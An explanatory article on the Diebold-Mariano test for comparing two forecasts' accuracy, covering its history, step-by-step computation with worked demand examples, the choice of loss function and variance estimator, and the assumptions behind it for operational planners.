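# The Diebold-Mariano test: comparing forecast accuracy, and when a significant difference matters in operational planning

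## The question the test answers and where it came from

The Diebold-Mariano test is a statistical method for comparing the accuracy of two sets of forecasts of the same outcomes. The economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano wrote it up in 1991, and it has since become the standard check in economic forecasting. A typical user has two forecast records, such as three years of monthly demand forecasts from a company's current system and from a proposed replacement, and one has a smaller average error. The test helps the user judge whether chance alone could easily have produced a gap of that size.

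Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, uses forecasts of US inflation to illustrate the problem. One set comes from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a regular poll of economists, and the other from the prices of inflation-indexed bonds, which reflect what investors expect inflation to be. In an illustrative case, the survey's mean squared error over some period is 1.80 and the bond market's is 1.92. The survey was more accurate over that period, but even equally good forecasters will almost never tie exactly over a finite record, so it remains open whether the survey is, in Diebold's words, "truly superior or merely lucky".

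### Errors, losses and pairs

A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast. If inflation is 3.0 percent and the forecast was 2.2 percent, the error is 0.8 percentage points. A forecast that was too high has a negative error. The forecast horizon, h, is how many periods ahead the forecast is made, so a monthly forecast made in January for April has a horizon of three. Errors tend to grow with the horizon because more can happen in the meantime, so a fair comparison uses forecasts with the same horizon.

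Positive and negative errors would cancel in a plain average, so forecasters use a loss function, a rule that turns each error into a penalty. Averaging the squared errors gives the mean squared error used in Diebold's example, and averaging the errors without their signs gives the mean absolute error. The choice of loss function can change which forecast ranks as more accurate. If one forecast misses demand by 10 units in the first month and by nothing in the second, and another misses by 6 units in both months, the first has the smaller mean absolute error (5 against 6) but the larger mean squared error (50 against 36). This happens because squaring gives more weight to large errors.

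The right loss function depends on the decision the user faces. Diebold and Lopez (1995) make this point in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination* and warn that forecast rankings may differ greatly from one loss function or horizon to another. A stock planner, for example, may lose far more from running 10 units short than from having 10 left over. Squared and absolute error don't capture this difference because they weight a shortage and a surplus of the same size equally.

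The two sets of forecasts are also paired, because they cover the same periods and the same shocks affect both. If an oil price spike pushes inflation 3.0 points above the survey forecast and 3.1 points above the bond market's, the squared losses are 9.00 and 9.61. If the errors in a quiet quarter are 0.3 and 0.5, the losses are 0.09 and 0.25. The survey's loss is a hundred times as large in the oil-spike quarter as in the quiet one, but the difference between the two forecasts' losses only changes from −0.16 to −0.61, because subtracting one loss from the other removes most of the shock's effect.

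That difference is the loss differential. For one period, it is the loss of the first forecast minus the loss of the second, so positive values favour the second. If the survey is the first forecast, the average differential in Diebold's example is 1.80 − 1.92, or −0.12. The test assesses whether such an average is distinguishable from zero.

### What "merely lucky" means

To judge whether a difference in accuracy could be luck, a statistician starts with a null hypothesis, a claim assumed true in order to see how badly the data fit it. Here the null hypothesis is that the expected loss differential is zero. "Expected" refers to the long-run average if the same forecasters continued indefinitely under the same conditions, not the average in the available record. Luger (2004), in the Bank of Canada working paper *Exact Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy*, describes the hypothesis more plainly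 as the two forecasts' errors causing the same average loss.

The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of an average loss differential at least as far from zero as the one observed. By convention, many researchers reject the null hypothesis and call the difference statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A p-value of 0.03 does not mean a 3 percent chance that the forecasts are equally good, because the calculation assumes that they are.

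A worse mistake is to take a high p-value as proof that two forecasts are equally accurate. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) avoids this mistake. It compared one-day-ahead forecasts of the S&P 500 share index from two types of neural network with the naive forecast that tomorrow's value will equal today's. Over 966 trading days, the naive forecast had a smaller squared error than either network. The DM statistic is the average loss differential divided by its estimated standard error, which is roughly how much that average would vary by chance from one record to another. The statistics for the two networks were 1.35 and 1.15, which give p-values of about 0.18 and 0.25 under the normal distribution, too high to reject equal accuracy. A failure to reject equal accuracy does not establish it, and the researchers concluded only that their data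 could not settle whether the networks and the naive forecast differed in accuracy.

How much an average can vary by chance depends on whether the errors in different periods are independent, and forecast errors often are not. They can be autocorrelated, meaning that they tend to resemble their own recent past, so that one month of large positive errors follows another. Long horizons produce autocorrelation because successive forecasts are affected by many of the same surprises. If one forecast is made in January for the following January and another in February for the following February, surprises from March through the next January affect both. That is eleven of the twelve months each forecast spans, so if one forecast turns out too low, the other probably will too. Even the best possible forecasts made h periods ahead can have errors that correlate with those of up to h − 1 neighbouring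 periods on either side. One-step-ahead errors can also be autocorrelated when the forecaster has overlooked some regularity in the series.

Forty monthly losses that arrive in runs carry less information than forty unrelated ones. Someone who treats them as unrelated will underestimate the role of chance, get p-values that are too small, and report differences that don't exist. Diebold and Lopez point out that the correction for autocorrelation can be substantial even when each month only slightly resembles the last, because the small contributions of many lags add up.

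### The tests that came before

The obvious way to compare two mean squared errors is to divide one by the other and look up the ratio in a table of the F distribution, the textbook reference for ratios of variances. Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, explains that this requires the errors to be normally distributed with a mean of zero, free of autocorrelation, and independent of the competing forecast's errors. Real forecast errors typically violate these conditions badly, especially the last, because the same shocks affect competing forecasts.

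Statisticians had a remedy for that last problem well before anyone applied it to forecasting. Morgan (1939), in *A test for the significance of the difference between the two variances*, derived a test for whether two correlated, normally distributed variables have the same variance. Its use for forecasts rests on a piece of school algebra. If e₁ and e₂ are the two errors in a given period, then

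e₁² − e₂² = (e₁ + e₂)(e₁ − e₂).

For each period, one computes the sum of the two errors and the difference between them. If both errors average zero, the expected value of the product on the right is the covariance of the sum and the difference, a measure of how far the two move together. The expected value of the left side is the gap between the two mean squared errors. So the forecasts have equal mean squared errors exactly when the sums and differences are uncorrelated, which a standard test for zero correlation can check. Although correlation between the two forecasts' errors invalidates the F test, Morgan found that stronger correlation increases the power of this test, its ability to detect a difference that exists.

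Clive Granger and Paul Newbold brought the idea into forecasting in 1977, and textbooks call the result the Morgan-Granger-Newbold test. Its simple form still requires errors without bias or autocorrelation. In 1980, Ashley, Granger and Richard Schmalensee built a regression version that handles both, which Ashley later described as usable but somewhat cumbersome. Both versions are limited to squared error, because the algebra relies on factoring a difference of squares. A difference of absolute values doesn't factor this way, and neither does a difference between two asymmetric cost functions like those a stock planner might have. There were few options for other measures of error. One was Herman Stekler's 1987 proposal to rank the forecasters by accuracy in every period and test whether their rank totals are similar, but ranking discards the size of the differences in accuracy.

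### What Diebold and Mariano relaxed

Diebold and Mariano based their test on the loss differential instead of the forecast errors. The user chooses a loss function, subtracts one forecast's losses from the other's, and tests whether the mean of the resulting series is zero. Because the test depends only on this series, Diebold and Mariano (1991), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I*, could allow a wide range of loss functions, including asymmetric ones. The forecast errors could also be biased, non-normal, autocorrelated, and correlated with the competing forecast's errors, all of which had caused problems for earlier tests. The test does require the loss differential to behave in a reasonably stable way over time.

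The published version, *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (Diebold and Mariano, 1995), added tests that are exact in small samples, including one that only counts how often each forecast has the smaller loss. The name "Diebold-Mariano test" nearly always refers to the test based on the average loss differential, which is justified for long records but only approximate for short ones.

The test can be used without knowing how the forecasts were made. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) notes that it remains valid for forecasts from unknown models, such as survey answers. Diebold adds market prices, expert judgment and third-party proprietary models. This suits operational planning well, because planners often have to compare forecasts from a vendor's closed software with numbers an experienced buyer has adjusted by hand. Diebold has also insisted that the test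 compares forecasts and not the models behind them, a distinction that much of the later literature ignored.

### From rejection to routine

Diebold wrote the paper with Mariano in the summer of 1991, while visiting the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. After a long delay, *Econometrica* rejected it with a quarter-page report that, as Diebold recalls, expressed bewilderment that anyone would care about the subject. The *Journal of Business & Economic Statistics* published it in 1995, and *Econometrica* published an extension of the test in 1996. In 2002, the *Journal of Business & Economic Statistics* reprinted the original paper among the ten most influential from the journal's first twenty years. By June 2026, the economics index EconPapers listed 5,455 citations of the paper.

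The Diebold-Mariano test changed what forecasters report. Kunst (2003) writes in *Testing for Relative Predictive Accuracy* that forecasters usually presented only a list of mean squared errors before 1995, but by the late 1990s hardly any forecasting study appeared in a major academic journal without the test or one of its refinements. Kunst was critical of this change. He and Costantini later called the added significance check "customary and often required" in *On the usefulness of the Diebold-Mariano test*. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) also describe it as routine in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*. The test remains standard practice. For example, *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026), which compares machine learning with older methods on Canadian inflation and unemployment, applies it to every pairing of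 a machine learning model with the best traditional one, on the grounds that a lower average error does not by itself establish greater accuracy.

### Two questions for a planner

Someone deciding whether to replace a forecasting system needs to know whether the difference in accuracy is real and whether it is large enough to act on. The Diebold-Mariano test addresses only the first question. Diebold and Lopez remarked that in many applications people also want to know how much the expected losses differ. The test statistic is a poor guide to that because dividing by the standard error removes the units. A DM statistic of 3 can come from a trivial difference over a very long record or a large difference over a short one.

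Taking square roots of the mean squared errors in Diebold's inflation example gives a typical miss of about 1.34 percentage points for the survey and 1.39 for the bond market. With enough quarters of data, a gap of that size would be statistically significant, but it is less than a twentieth of a percentage point and would probably change few decisions.

In a warehouse, a more accurate forecast may not change what a planner orders. A planner who orders in pallets of 500 will buy three pallets whether the forecast is 1,430 units or 1,460, so if the better system only makes corrections that small, the orders stay the same however low the p-value is. Another planner may have only twelve months of forecasts, too few to rule out luck, for a product whose stockouts are very expensive. If the new system costs nothing to adopt, a p-value of 0.20 is a weak reason to keep the old one.

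## How the test is computed from paired forecast errors

The test computes a single statistic from two columns of forecast errors. The arithmetic is simple enough for a spreadsheet, but choosing the loss function and estimating the standard error require the most judgment.

### From two forecast records to one series

The user first lines up the two records by the month each forecast is about, not the month it was issued. With a two-month horizon, the forecast issued in January belongs in the March row and the one issued in February belongs in the April row. Each row must contain the outcome and one forecast from each system, both with the same horizon. If either system has no forecast for a month, the user drops the whole row.

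The analyst may also have to choose which version of the outcomes to use, because organisations revise their figures. In *ForeComp*, a paper on software for these tests, Shin and Schor (2026) repeated an earlier comparison between the Survey of Professional Forecasters and a simple model that predicts US output growth from its own past. For forecasts of the current quarter, the p-value was 0.020 using the first published growth figures and 0.070 using the figures published a quarter later. A company has a similar choice if returns or late orders change its recorded sales.

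The user then applies the loss function L to both errors in each row and subtracts. For period t, the loss differential is

dₜ = L(e₁ₜ) − L(e₂ₜ).

Suppose a planner compares the current system (the first forecast) with a proposed one (the second) on monthly demand for a bulk material, using absolute error. Demand in March is 50.0 tonnes. The current system forecast 42.0 and the proposed one 54.8, so the errors are 8.0 and −4.8, and the loss differential is 8.0 − 4.8 = 3.2 tonnes in favour of the proposed system. Over T periods, the average is

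d̄ = (1/T) Σ dₜ.

### The standard error

If the months were unrelated, the variance of this average would be the variance of the differentials divided by T. When they are related, covariances come in. The variance of a sum of two quantities is the sum of their variances plus twice their covariance, and in a sum of T monthly differentials every pair of months adds twice its covariance in the same way. A long record has nearly T pairs of adjacent months, nearly T pairs two months apart, and so on. The variance of the average is therefore approximately

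(1/T)(γ₀ + 2γ₁ + 2γ₂ + …),

where γ₀ is the variance of the differentials and γⱼ is their autocovariance at lag j, the covariance between differentials j months apart. The expression in the second pair of brackets is the long-run variance, ω². The sample estimate of each autocovariance is

γ̂ⱼ = (1/T) Σ (dₜ − d̄)(dₜ₋ⱼ − d̄), summed over t = j + 1, …, T.

The sum of sample autocovariances has to stop before the last available lag. Deviations from a sample average always sum to zero, so the full sum, with each autocovariance after γ̂₀ counted twice, is exactly zero for any data.

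Diebold and Mariano took the stopping point from the forecast horizon, because the errors of optimal forecasts share surprises only with those up to h − 1 months away. Diebold and Lopez express this as a formula, which for a two-month horizon gives the March error as

e(March) = ε(March) + b·ε(February),

where ε is a month's surprise and b is the share of it that carries over into the next month. The April error also contains the March surprise, but the May error has no surprise in common with the March one. The original estimator therefore stops at lag h − 1:

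ω̂² = γ̂₀ + 2(γ̂₁ + γ̂₂ + … + γ̂ₕ₋₁).

For one-step forecasts this is just the variance. The DM statistic is the average divided by its standard error:

DM = d̄ / √(ω̂²/T).

If the two forecasts have the same expected loss and the record is long, the DM statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so it falls outside ±1.96 only about 5 percent of the time.

The h − 1 rule relies on the forecasts being optimal, and real forecasts may not be. Shin and Schor note that autocorrelation can extend further when forecasters use a poor model or have to estimate its parameters. Harvey and colleagues add that if large errors come in clusters, the differentials need more lags. The rule can also include more lags than necessary. Diebold and Lopez point out that the two systems' errors may share the autocorrelation that the overlap creates, in which case subtraction can remove it.

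### A twelve-month example

Suppose the planner has twelve months of two-month-ahead forecasts, so T = 12 and h = 2. The loss differentials, in tonnes, are

3.2, 1.2, −0.8, 2.2, 4.2, 2.2, −1.8, 0.2, 3.2, 1.2, −0.8, 0.2.

They sum to 14.4, so the mean is 1.2. Subtracting the mean from each leaves the deviations

2, 0, −2, 1, 3, 1, −3, −1, 2, 0, −2, −1.

Their squares sum to 38, which gives γ̂₀ = 38/12 = 3.167. Multiplying each deviation by the one before it gives eleven products that sum to 4, so γ̂₁ = 4/12 = 0.333. The rest follows:

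ω̂² = 3.167 + 2 × 0.333 = 3.833

standard error = √(3.833/12) = 0.565

DM = 1.2/0.565 = 2.12

The two-sided p-value is 0.034, so the test rejects equal accuracy at the 5 percent level. However, the HLN correction, an adjustment for short records like this one, would lower the statistic to 1.86, and the test would no longer reject at that level. Ignoring the autocovariance would give a standard error of 0.514 and a DM statistic of 2.34. The correlation between neighbouring months is only about 0.1, but it makes the standard error 10 percent larger.

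### Bartlett weights and the choice of lags

The original formula can produce a negative variance estimate. In the twelve-month record, the products of deviations two months apart sum to −29, so γ̂₂ = −2.417. If the same differentials had come from three-month-ahead forecasts, the h − 1 rule would include this term, and the long-run variance would be 3.833 − 4.833 = −1.0. A negative number has no real square root, so the DM statistic could not be computed.

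Newey and West (1986), in *A Simple, Positive Semi-Definite, Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Consistent Covariance Matrix*, offered an estimator that cannot go negative. It gives less weight to longer lags, and the usual choice is the Bartlett weights, which fall in a straight line. If m is the longest lag included,

ω̂² = γ̂₀ + 2 Σ (1 − j/(m + 1)) γ̂ⱼ, summed over j = 1, …, m.

With m = 1, the lag-1 autocovariance gets a weight of one half, the long-run variance is 3.5, and the DM statistic is 2.22. But this weighting also understates the effect of real autocorrelation.

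Users of Bartlett weights often set m from the length of the record instead of the horizon. Shin and Schor's standard Bartlett test follows a later rule by Newey and West, which computes 4(T/100)^(2/9) and rounds up. For twelve months the result is 3. Shin and Schor write the weights as 1 − j/M, so their M of 3 corresponds to an m of 2, a difference in notation that can easily put someone off by one lag. The estimators give these results for the same twelve numbers:

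| Autocovariances included | Long-run variance | Standard error | DM | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.167 | 0.514 | 2.34 | 0.019 |
| Lag 1, full weight (the h − 1 rule) | 3.833 | 0.565 | 2.12 | 0.034 |
| Lag 1, Bartlett weight | 3.500 | 0.540 | 2.22 | 0.026 |
| Lags 1 and 2, Bartlett weights | 2.000 | 0.408 | 2.94 | 0.003 |
| Lags 1 and 2, full weight | −1.000 | none | none | none |

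The lag-2 autocovariance causes most of the spread. In theory it should be close to zero for two-month-ahead forecasts, but here it is three quarters the size of the variance. Chance would not usually produce a value that large, even with only twelve months of data, so a careful planner would look for a regular pattern in the errors before trusting any of these p-values.

In economic data the autocovariances are more often positive, so including them usually lowers the statistic. When Shin and Schor compared the survey's current-quarter forecasts of output growth with a no-change forecast over forty quarters, the DM statistic was 2.79 without autocovariances and 2.24 with Bartlett-weighted ones. Averaging the losses over longer periods before testing can also reduce autocorrelation. *Electricity Market Predictability* (2025) averages daily differences in squared error within each month and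 tests the monthly series.

Because the estimator affects the result this much, readers need to know which one a study used, and the name alone may not identify it. In *Forecasting in the Fog*, a study of US inflation forecasts, Agyekum and Obese (2026) call their correction "Newey–West-type", but their formula gives full weight to every autocovariance up to lag h − 1, as the original estimator does.

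### One-sided and two-sided versions

The two-sided test checks for a difference in accuracy in either direction and rejects equal accuracy at the 5 percent level when DM is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The one-sided test checks only whether a particular forecast is better. A positive differential means the second forecast had the smaller loss, so a test for its superiority rejects when DM is above 1.645. In the twelve-month example, the one-sided p-value is 0.017, half the two-sided one.

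A one-sided test suits a planner who will replace the current system only if the proposed one is better, since a tie and a loss lead to the same decision. The planner has to choose the direction before seeing the results. Choosing it afterwards to favour whichever forecast is ahead raises the chance of rejecting when the forecasts are equally good from 5 percent to about 10 percent.

The direction of the test is easy to get backwards in software. *Diebold-Mariano test for predictive accuracy*, by Athanasopoulos and Kuroptev, documents a widely used R function in which the option "greater" tests whether the second method is more accurate. The name refers to the loss differential, not the first method's accuracy. The function's default horizon is one, so a user who doesn't change it for two-month-ahead forecasts will omit the lag-1 autocovariance.

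### The test as a regression

Diebold points out that a regression of the loss differential on a constant gives the same test. The model is

dₜ = α + uₜ,

where uₜ is the deviation in period t. The least-squares estimate of α is the average differential, 1.2 in the example. Ordinary regression output would show a t-statistic of 2.24, because it ignores autocovariances and divides the sum of squares by 11 instead of 12. Standard errors that allow for autocorrelation give 2.12 with the h − 1 rule or 2.22 with one Bartlett lag.

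The regression form makes it possible to test where one forecast is better. Diebold suggests adding an indicator for the business cycle, and a planner could add one for the season or for promotions:

dₜ = α + β·pₜ + uₜ,

where pₜ is 1 in months with a promotion and 0 otherwise. Suppose that promotions ran in months 1, 4, 5, 6 and 9 of the example. The average differential is 3.0 tonnes in those months and −0.09 in the other seven, so the estimate of α is −0.09 and that of β is 3.09. All of the proposed system's advantage would then come from promotions, and the planner might use it only for those months. A test of β = 0 checks whether the advantage differs between the two kinds of month, and a joint test of α = β = 0 checks whether the systems are equally accurate in both.

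The added variable should be something the planner knew when the forecasts came out. A promotion calendar meets this condition, but "months when demand turned out to be high" does not. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates the problem with 10,000 simulated outcomes. One forecaster knew the true mean of each outcome, and another always added 2.5 to that mean. Over all outcomes, their mean squared errors were 0.67 and 6.96. Over only the outcomes above a high threshold, roughly the top 5 percent, the informed forecaster's error was 2.12 and the biased one's was 1.61, because selecting high outcomes favours a forecaster who always predicts high ones.

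### The square root of T

Moving T out of the standard error gives another form of the statistic:

DM = √T × (d̄/ω̂).

The ratio d̄/ω̂ is a standardised difference, the average advantage divided by a measure of its month-to-month variation that allows for autocorrelation. In the example it is 1.2/1.958, or 0.613, and multiplying by √12 gives 2.12 again. If the ratio stays the same, quadrupling the number of months doubles the statistic.

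*Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) treats the numerator as a return and the long-run variance as a risk, and notes that this risk measure counts upside and downside variation alike. An unusually good month can therefore weaken the evidence. If the differential in month 5 of the example were 14.2 instead of 4.2, the proposed system's average advantage would rise from 1.2 to 2.03 tonnes, but the DM statistic would fall from 2.12 to 1.64, and the test would no longer reject equal accuracy.

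A large average advantage can fall short of significance for the same reason. Agyekum and Obese compared gradient boosting, a machine learning method, with the Phillips curve, a traditional model that predicts inflation from unemployment. Over 206 forecasts made six months ahead, the root mean squared error was 0.91 percentage points for gradient boosting and 1.40 for the Phillips curve, but the DM statistic was only −1.67 (p = 0.097). The statistic is negative because gradient boosting, which had the smaller error, is the first forecast. These figures imply a standardised difference of about −0.12, so the month-to-month variation, adjusted for autocorrelation, was roughly eight times the average advantage.

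### How the loss function can reverse the verdict

As Lerch and colleagues explain, the best forecast under squared error is the mean of the possible outcomes, and the best under absolute error is the median. The two can be far apart when demand is skewed. Suppose a spare part sells 2 units in each of 60 months and 12 units in each of another 40, in no predictable order. One system always forecasts the median, 2, and another always forecasts the mean, 6.

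When demand is 2, the low forecast misses by 0 units and the high forecast by 4. When demand is 12, they miss by 10 and 6. With absolute error, the loss differential is −4 in 60 months and +4 in 40, an average of −0.8 in favour of the low forecast. With squared error, it is −16 in 60 months and +64 in 40, an average of +16 in favour of the high forecast. If the differentials are not autocorrelated, the DM statistics are −2.04 and 4.08. Both tests reject equal accuracy at the 5 percent level, but in opposite directions.

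Businesses often use the absolute percentage error, which divides the size of each miss by the outcome. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) suggests this is because they mostly forecast demand, sales and costs, which are never negative. Dividing by the outcome makes misses count for more in months with low outcomes. For the spare part, the low forecast has an average percentage error of 33 percent and the high one 140 percent, and the DM statistic is −9.33. A planner who relied on this result would choose the low forecast, which is 10 units short in four months out of ten.

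Each of these verdicts is correct for a different question, so which one to act on depends on the decision the user has to make. The user can even use the cost of a miss as the loss. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) recommends either announcing the loss function in advance or asking forecasters for a specific quantity, such as the mean or the median, and scoring them with a loss function that suits it. Fixing the loss in advance also stops the user from trying several and reporting the one that rejects the null hypothesis of equal accuracy.

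### Counting wins instead of averaging losses

The exact tests from the 1995 paper, the sign test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, need no estimate of the long-run variance. The sign test counts the periods with a positive loss differential. If the periods are independent and each forecast is equally likely to have the smaller loss, this count has the same distribution as the number of heads in T tosses of a fair coin. The null hypothesis is that the median loss differential, rather than the mean, is zero. For the spare part, the forecast of 2 has the smaller loss in 60 of the 100 months under absolute, squared or percentage error, so the sign test gives the same result for all three. It does not account for the much larger misses in the other 40 months.

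The Wilcoxon signed-rank test takes some account of the differentials' size. It ranks them by absolute value, smallest first, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. Its null hypothesis is that the differentials are distributed symmetrically around zero. Diebold and Lopez note that the mean and median are equal under symmetry, so this null hypothesis is closer to the main test's, but the user has to check whether symmetry is realistic.

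In the twelve-month example, nine of the differentials are positive. If the months were independent, the sign test's two-sided p-value would be 0.146. The ranks of the positive differentials sum to 64, against an expected 39, which is close to the threshold for 5 percent significance. But neighbouring two-month-ahead forecasts overlap, so the months are not independent. To handle this, Diebold and Lopez split the record into h separate series, here the odd and the even months, test each at the 5 percent level divided by h, and reject equal accuracy if any test does. The proposed system is more accurate in three of the six odd months and all six even ones. Even six out of six has a two-sided p-value of 0.031, above the required 0.025, so neither test could reject with a record this short. Diebold and Lopez also allow testing just one of the series at the full 5 percent level, but here that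 would reject equal accuracy only if the even months were chosen.

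## What the test assumes about the difference in losses over time

The p-value from a DM test can be badly wrong if the loss differential behaves erratically over time. Diebold states the requirement as a single assumption: the loss differential is covariance stationary. This has three parts:

- E(dₜ) = μ in every period, so the expected differential never changes.
- cov(dₜ, dₜ₋ⱼ) = γⱼ in every period, so the covariance between two differentials depends only on how far apart they are.
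- The variance of dₜ is positive and finite.

The null hypothesis of equal accuracy then adds that μ is zero.

The assumption applies only to the difference between the two losses. It doesn't restrict the outcomes, the forecasts or the methods that produce them. Demand can grow, both systems can make larger errors every year, and the forecasts don't have to be optimal.

Besides being covariance stationary, the differentials must be weakly dependent for the normal distribution to apply. This means that the link between distant periods fades fast enough for the long-run variance to be finite. The central limit theorem, which says averages of many observations are approximately normal, needs a condition of this kind. Suppose a single coin toss decides which of two forecasts will be better by exactly one unit in every period from then on. Before the toss, the expected differential is zero in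 every period, the variance is one, and the covariance between any two periods is also one, so the differentials are covariance stationary. But their average will be +1 or −1 however long the record is, and it will never settle near zero.

### Why the assumption often holds

Diebold concedes that no economic series is exactly covariance stationary but defends the assumption as a useful approximation. He argues in part that forecasters try to remove predictable patterns from their errors. They may not fully succeed, but errors that wander without limit would be an extreme failure.

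He also argues that trends in the two losses can cancel. Suppose both losses contain the same wandering component xₜ:

L(e₁ₜ) = xₜ + ε₁ₜ and L(e₂ₜ) = xₜ + ε₂ₜ.

The shared trend then cancels, leaving a loss differential of ε₁ₜ − ε₂ₜ, which is stationary if both ε terms are, even though neither loss is. For example, a company's sales might triple over six years while both systems' typical errors grow by 40 units and the gap between them stays around 2 units. The trend cancels completely only if it adds the same amount to both losses. If one system's errors are always 10 percent smaller, a gap of 2 units will widen to 6 as sales and errors triple. Dividing both losses by a recent average of sales would remove most of that trend.

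A loss differential that seems to jump between levels can still be stationary if the jumps follow a stable random pattern. For example, a system that handles supply disruptions better will have a higher average advantage during disruptions. If disruptions begin and end with constant probabilities, the differential can be stationary, but its average is reliable only when the record contains many disruptions. Re-estimating a model as data accumulate disturbs stationarity, though Diebold thinks this effect may be small.

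Diebold's most important argument, in his view, is that users can check whether the assumption holds. He recommends plotting the loss differential, examining its autocorrelations, and testing for trends, breaks and unit roots. A series has a unit root if shocks to it never fade, as when each value is the previous one plus a new random change. The plot is the best place to start because it usually makes a step, a steady drift or one extreme month obvious. Autocorrelations that remain large well beyond h − 1 lags are another warning sign.

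### When the differentials are strongly autocorrelated

Positive autocorrelation reduces the information in a record. In a common model, each deviation from the mean is ρ times the previous one plus a new shock, and the long-run variance is the ordinary variance times (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). That multiplier is 3 when ρ is 0.5 and 19 when ρ is 0.9. With ρ at 0.9, 48 monthly differentials contain about as much information about their mean as two and a half independent ones.

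If the analyst estimated the long-run variance correctly, autocorrelation in the loss differences would only reduce the test's power. But the estimate comes from the same short record and usually includes only a few lags. When autocorrelation is strong, the estimate leaves out much of the variance, so the standard error is too small and the test rejects equal accuracy too often when it is true.

Laura Coroneo and Fabrizio Iacone measured both effects in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*. In their simulations, the outcome is the sum of a constant, a slowly moving component and random noise. The first forecast includes only the slow component, and the second includes only the constant. They initially chose the constant so that both forecasts had the same expected squared error, then reduced it so that the first forecast's expected squared error was one unit lower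 than the second's. They repeated each case 10,000 times.

The table gives results for 50 forecasts, using Bartlett weights and fixed-smoothing critical values, which are rejection thresholds that allow for the error in estimating the long-run variance. The second column gives the autocorrelation a user would see in the differentials themselves, derived from their equations. The third column gives the rejection rate, which would be 5 percent for a reliable test.

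| Autocorrelation of the slow component | Autocorrelation of the differentials (equal accuracy) | Rejections when accuracy is equal | Rejections when one forecast is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 6% | 55% |
| 0.8 | 0.26 | 15% | 16% |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 31% | 26% |
| 0.95 | 0.65 | 50% | 47% |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 80% | 79% |

By the third row, the test rejects almost equally often whether or not the forecasts differ in accuracy, so a rejection provides almost no information. Rejection rates are higher further down, but they are just as high when accuracy is equal, so the test has not regained power. Part of the early fall in power comes from the variance of the differentials, which also rises in this design. The false rejections come from autocorrelation, and they start at a level that many users would consider harmless.

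Adding more forecasts lowers the false-rejection rate only slowly. With 100 forecasts, the rate in the fifth row is still 45 percent. Including every available lag lowers the rate to 28 percent with 50 forecasts, but also cuts power from 87 to 65 percent when there is no autocorrelation. Coroneo and Iacone add that automatic rules for choosing the number of lags avoid the worst results but don't solve the problem. They also mention newer sequential tests that need no assumption about dependence, although these require the loss differential to stay within known bounds.

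### Why a poor benchmark can be hard to beat

Forecasters often compare a new method with a naive benchmark, such as a constant, because it is easy to produce and always available. This comparison is likely to make the difference in losses strongly autocorrelated. A good forecast follows slow movements in the outcome, so its errors don't contain them. A constant forecast misses these movements, and its losses stay high for as long as the outcome stays far from the constant. The slow movement therefore appears in only one of the two losses, and the cancellation Diebold describes doesn't happen.

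A good forecast may therefore beat a poor benchmark less convincingly than it beats a close rival. Suppose a planner has 48 months of one-month-ahead forecasts from a new system. Its absolute error is on average 2 units smaller than the current system's, and the differentials have a standard deviation of 5 and no autocorrelation. The standard error is 5/√48, or 0.72, and the DM statistic is 2.77. The planner also compares the new system with the flat monthly figure in the company's budget. Demand has drifted far from the budget for long stretches, so the average advantage is 10 units, with a standard deviation of 15 and an autocorrelation that is 0.9 at a lag of one month and decays as in the model above. With the correct long-run variance, the standard error is 15 × √(19/48), or 9.4, and the DM statistic is only 1.06.

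Coroneo and Iacone call this feature "perverse and undesirable", but it has some merit. The budget figure did badly because of one or two long drifts in demand, and it might have done better on a record with different drifts. The planner still has good reason to prefer the new system, because a constant forecast cannot respond to drift. That reason comes from knowing how the two forecasts work, which the test does not take into account.

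Their application to euro-area inflation shows how unstable the test's result can become. They forecast annual inflation one to eight quarters ahead with a simple model based on past inflation, and compared its forecasts with a constant 2 percent and with average inflation over the previous ten years. The evaluation covered the 44 quarters from 2010 to 2020. One quarter ahead, the mean squared error was 0.135 for the model, 0.970 for the ten-year average and 1.418 for the constant. The model's losses had almost no autocorrelation (−0.09), but the loss differentials had autocorrelations of 0.85 against the average and 0.86 against the constant.

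With Bartlett weights and a short lag window, the one-quarter-ahead DM statistics were 3.06 against the ten-year average and 3.53 against the constant, both significant. Coroneo and Iacone did not trust short windows with so much autocorrelation, so they also estimated the long-run variance from the slowest cycles in the differentials, which capture persistence better. When they used only the slowest one or two cycles, no comparison at any horizon was significant at the 5 percent level, although the constant's one-quarter-ahead squared error was ten times the model's. With Bartlett weights on all the autocovariances, the test again favoured the model one quarter ahead.

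The application supports only half of the paradox, because it does not include a close rival. The constant was the worse of the two benchmarks, and at short horizons the model usually had a larger DM statistic against the constant than against the ten-year average. The application does show that the choice of variance estimator can determine the result even when the difference in accuracy is very large.

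Coroneo and Iacone recommend a unit-root test as a preliminary check, but the usual version takes a unit root as its null hypothesis, so in short records a failure to reject may reflect only a lack of data. The test failed to reject for the model's own errors at every horizon beyond one quarter, which Coroneo and Iacone attribute to low power.

### When the better forecast changes

The assumption also fails if the expected differential changes during the record. If a new system is 6 units more accurate than the old one for two years and 6 units less accurate for the next two, the average differential is zero, and the DM test will probably not reject equal accuracy. That result fairly describes the four years as a whole, but it would mislead a planner choosing a system for next month.

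Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi designed the fluctuation test for such cases in 2010. It moves a window of k periods through the record and calculates a DM-type statistic at each position:

F = (sum of the k differentials in the window) / (ω̂√k),

where ω̂ is the square root of the long-run variance estimated from the whole record. The test uses the largest absolute value of F. Because the largest of many statistics will often exceed 1.96 by chance, it needs a higher threshold. For windows covering 30 percent of the record, the 5 percent threshold is 3.01.

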